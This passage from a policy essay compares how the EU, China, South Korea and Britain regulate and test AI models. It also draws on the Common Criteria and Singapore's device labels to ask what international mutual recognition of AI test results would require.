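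The official reason for the delay was that the standards were unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before they had to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties once that material was available, and no later than the present dates. The European Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, since companies sit on the committees that write the standards, and a start date that depended on the standards would have rewarded any company that slowed the work down.

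In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission at first refused. The American government was applying pressure too. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. We can't tell from the sequence of events how much either kind of pressure mattered. The standards were late anyway, which gave the Commission a reason to delay that it could defend in public.

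Civil society groups opposed the change. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a historic rollback of digital rights. The European Parliament passed the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). But the delay did not satisfy critics who think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time.

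The delay has drawbacks beyond the extra 16 months without the rules. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money well before rivals that waited, so every company now has a reason to doubt the next deadline. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify. An AI tutor launched in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for as long as its maker made only small changes.

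### What China and South Korea require

China already checks AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion, a category that includes most chatbots. The authorities can hold up a filing, so in practice the requirement works much like a licence.

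The company does much of the testing itself. A technical document from February 2024, on which China later based a national standard, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Because the risks include content that violates "core socialist values", as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, another government might have no use for the result even if it could check the calculations.

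Chinese companies file most of these services. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and foreign device makers have tended to use Chinese models there, as Samsung did when it used Baidu's model in its Galaxy S24 phones. China's scheme therefore provides little evidence of whether leading Western developers would accept a foreign government's test to keep a market.

South Korea has tried harder to include foreign companies. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Foreign providers that meet a size threshold, such as an average of a million Korean users a day, must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce the risks. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, have further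 duties.

Certification under the Korean law is voluntary. The government supports private bodies that test and certify AI. Under the law, companies should try to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it, and public bodies should give preference to certified products. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, has offered a certificate of AI trustworthiness since 2023.

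The Korean law shows that a medium-sized country can place legal obligations on foreign developers, but its demands are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that accepts those terms might still refuse to submit every new model for approval.

### Britain depends on consent

Britain's AISI can test frontier models before release only if their developers agree, because it has no legal power to compel access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2024 a parliamentary committee was already worried by reports that the institute could not get some models in time, according to Computer Weekly.

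In September 2026 the developers' own government was the obstacle. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

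The Trump administration then reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. A British law against selling untested models might not have helped, because if Washington told a company not to hand over its model for testing, the company would have to stay out of the British market.

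On 19 October, the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) criticised the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reading it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish refusal. She warned that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

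On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his fear that Britain might pass such a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

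### Would a developer really stay away?

Whether a developer would leave depends largely on the size of the market. Suppose a developer earns £300 million a year in Britain, and a compulsory test costs £5 million and delays one release a year by 45 days. If it earned nothing during the delay, it would lose about £37 million, so complying would cost £42 million a year, far less than the £300 million it would lose by leaving. It would have reason to object to the test, but not to leave. In a market a hundredth of the size, it would earn £3 million, less than the test costs, and would do better to stay away. A threat to leave is therefore more credible against small countries than against Britain, though a developer might also leave a larger market to discourage other governments from copying the rule.

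Past releases suggest that late arrival is a real risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, studied the release of 375 language models. Compared with the United States, at least 11 per cent came late or not at all to the EU, and 7 per cent to Britain. Euronews (2026) reported that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, for instance, reached the EU 71 days late. Meta delayed or withheld 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

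*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the regulatory delays to data protection law and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. This is only partly reassuring about the delays a testing law might cause, because the Act doesn't require government approval before a frontier model goes on sale.

The pattern has also changed. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that in the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They did limit some models to selected users, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI thinks that American security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access more than European regulation does. Reynolds's fear is therefore reasonable, but Britain could lose access even without passing a law.

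### How the Common Criteria work

The usual way to avoid repeated assessments is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificates or test results. Governments have done this for security products such as firewalls and smart cards since 1998, under what is now the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Before that, the United States and several European countries had separate criteria. *As you like it*, by the testing firm atsec, says governments came to see separate criteria as a poor way forward as they relied more on commercial products.

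A firewall maker first writes down what its product protects against and how. A licensed laboratory tests the product and examines its design, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The other members then accept that certificate without repeating the evaluation. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

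The evaluation has seven assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Members used to accept one another's certificates up to EAL 4. Since September 2014 they have accepted new ones only up to EAL 2, unless the product was evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a shared list of requirements and tests for one type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, sets out these limits.

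One reason for the change was that evaluations could take so long that the certified version was out of date when the certificate arrived, according to *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a technical guide. Another was that results were hard to repeat and compare, since higher levels depend more on an evaluator's judgement and two firewall makers could hold the same level after promising quite different things. A shared profile sets the same promises and tests for every maker. Agreeing on such profiles took time, and Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* describes several years of difficult transition among the 26 countries that were then members.

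Some European countries kept a separate agreement to recognise higher levels among themselves. This suggests that a small group of countries that work closely together can accept more of one another's judgement than a large group can. An encyclopedia entry on the standard, *IEC 15408*, records worries that the wider arrangement has no permanent staff to monitor compliance and little control over how makers produce a product after certification. The worry about control after certification applies strongly to AI products that change every month.

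### How other countries came to accept Singapore's label

Singapore's label for connected devices started from simpler tests and gained recognition one country at a time. Finland was first, and Germany followed in October 2022. South Korea signed in 2024, and agreements took effect with Britain in January 2026 and with Japan in June 2026. Japan was the fifth country, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*. The agency also has a recognition agreement with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body.

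The governments did not need identical schemes. Germany has a single label, which Singapore treats as equivalent to its Level 2, and Germany accepts Singapore's labels from Level 2 upwards (Digital Watch, *Singapore and Germany signed mutual recognition arrangement on cybersecurity consumer IoT labels*). Singapore's agreement with Britain is less balanced. A product with any level of Singapore's label counts as meeting Britain's law on device security, but a product that meets the British law gets only a simpler application for Level 1 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, 2025). The British law covers only a few basic protections and relies on the maker's own declaration, so greater recognition would be hard to justify.

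Countries could match levels this way because they had mostly built their schemes on the same European standard for consumer devices, and because a laboratory in any country can check whether a camera has a default password. The agreements also let each country raise its minimum, as Singapore plans to do for routers.

The next step may be a common set of requirements. In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative*, Singapore, Britain, Germany, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and others state that they intend to consider one. Six years after Singapore launched its own label, a single label accepted everywhere is still a long way off.

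### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI agreement would have to begin with narrow claims that laboratories can check with repeatable tests, such as how often an AI tutor alerts an adult when a pupil mentions self-harm. Countries would need to agree on what counts as a failure and how to describe the version tested, including any filters around the model.

Even then, two good laboratories would often disagree about a borderline product. Under the invented pass mark of 995 referrals in 1,000 conversations, a tutor whose true failure rate is exactly 0.5 per cent has about a 62 per cent chance of passing each time. If two countries test it separately, one will pass it and the other will fail it about 47 per cent of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). An agreement must therefore specify whose result counts. It also needs a shared record of failures, so that a maker cannot try one country after another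 until a bad product passes.

Some tests would have to be local, because a tutor tested in English may miss a warning that a pupil writes in Korean slang. The benefit of recognition depends on how much can be shared. Suppose an assessment costs £20,000, of which £15,000 pays for tests that any country could use and £5,000 for local tests and the final decision. Ten separate assessments cost £200,000. If the ten countries share the common test results but each runs its own local tests and makes its own decision, the total is £65,000. If they all accept one country's certificate, the total is £20,000, but no local tests are done for the other nine.

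In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched an international network of national AI institutes, which has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. China was not among them. In the network's first joint exercise, institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise led by Singapore tested two models in ten languages, and another in 2025 looked at AI agents.

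Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several institutes, including the American one, use AISI's open-source testing tool, Inspect. Sharing a tool makes it easier for one institute to rerun another's test, much as shared protection profiles make it easier to repeat tests of firewalls. But the network's joint work has produced methods and findings, not certificates that members must accept.

Governments may not want to go much further for sensitive uses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves argue that parts of critical national infrastructure will need "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms. A power company's AI system might then need a British assessor even if a French one had run identical tests. In the September dispute, Washington similarly wanted to see new models before an ally did.

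### What agreement on tests would leave unsolved

Agreement on tests would help the makers of ordinary products most. A company that sells an AI tutor in ten countries would save much of the cost of repeated assessment, and the time saved would probably be worth even more. Small countries would also gain. In the earlier example, the developer stayed out of a market worth £3 million because the test cost £5 million. It would have a reason to enter if that country accepted a test already done elsewhere.

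A common test would not remove the fear of foreign rivals, because developers would have to take it only if their governments required it. It would not settle disputes over values either. China, for example, would still want its political tests, which other countries would reject. Two governments could also accept the same measurement of a frontier model but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

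A developer's home government could still forbid it to share its model. Only an agreement between governments, including at least the United States, could deal with that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The political climate is unfavourable because, according to CSIS, international AI meetings have shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A government that wants companies' support sooner could start with shared tests for products such as AI tutors, where no country fears losing a race.
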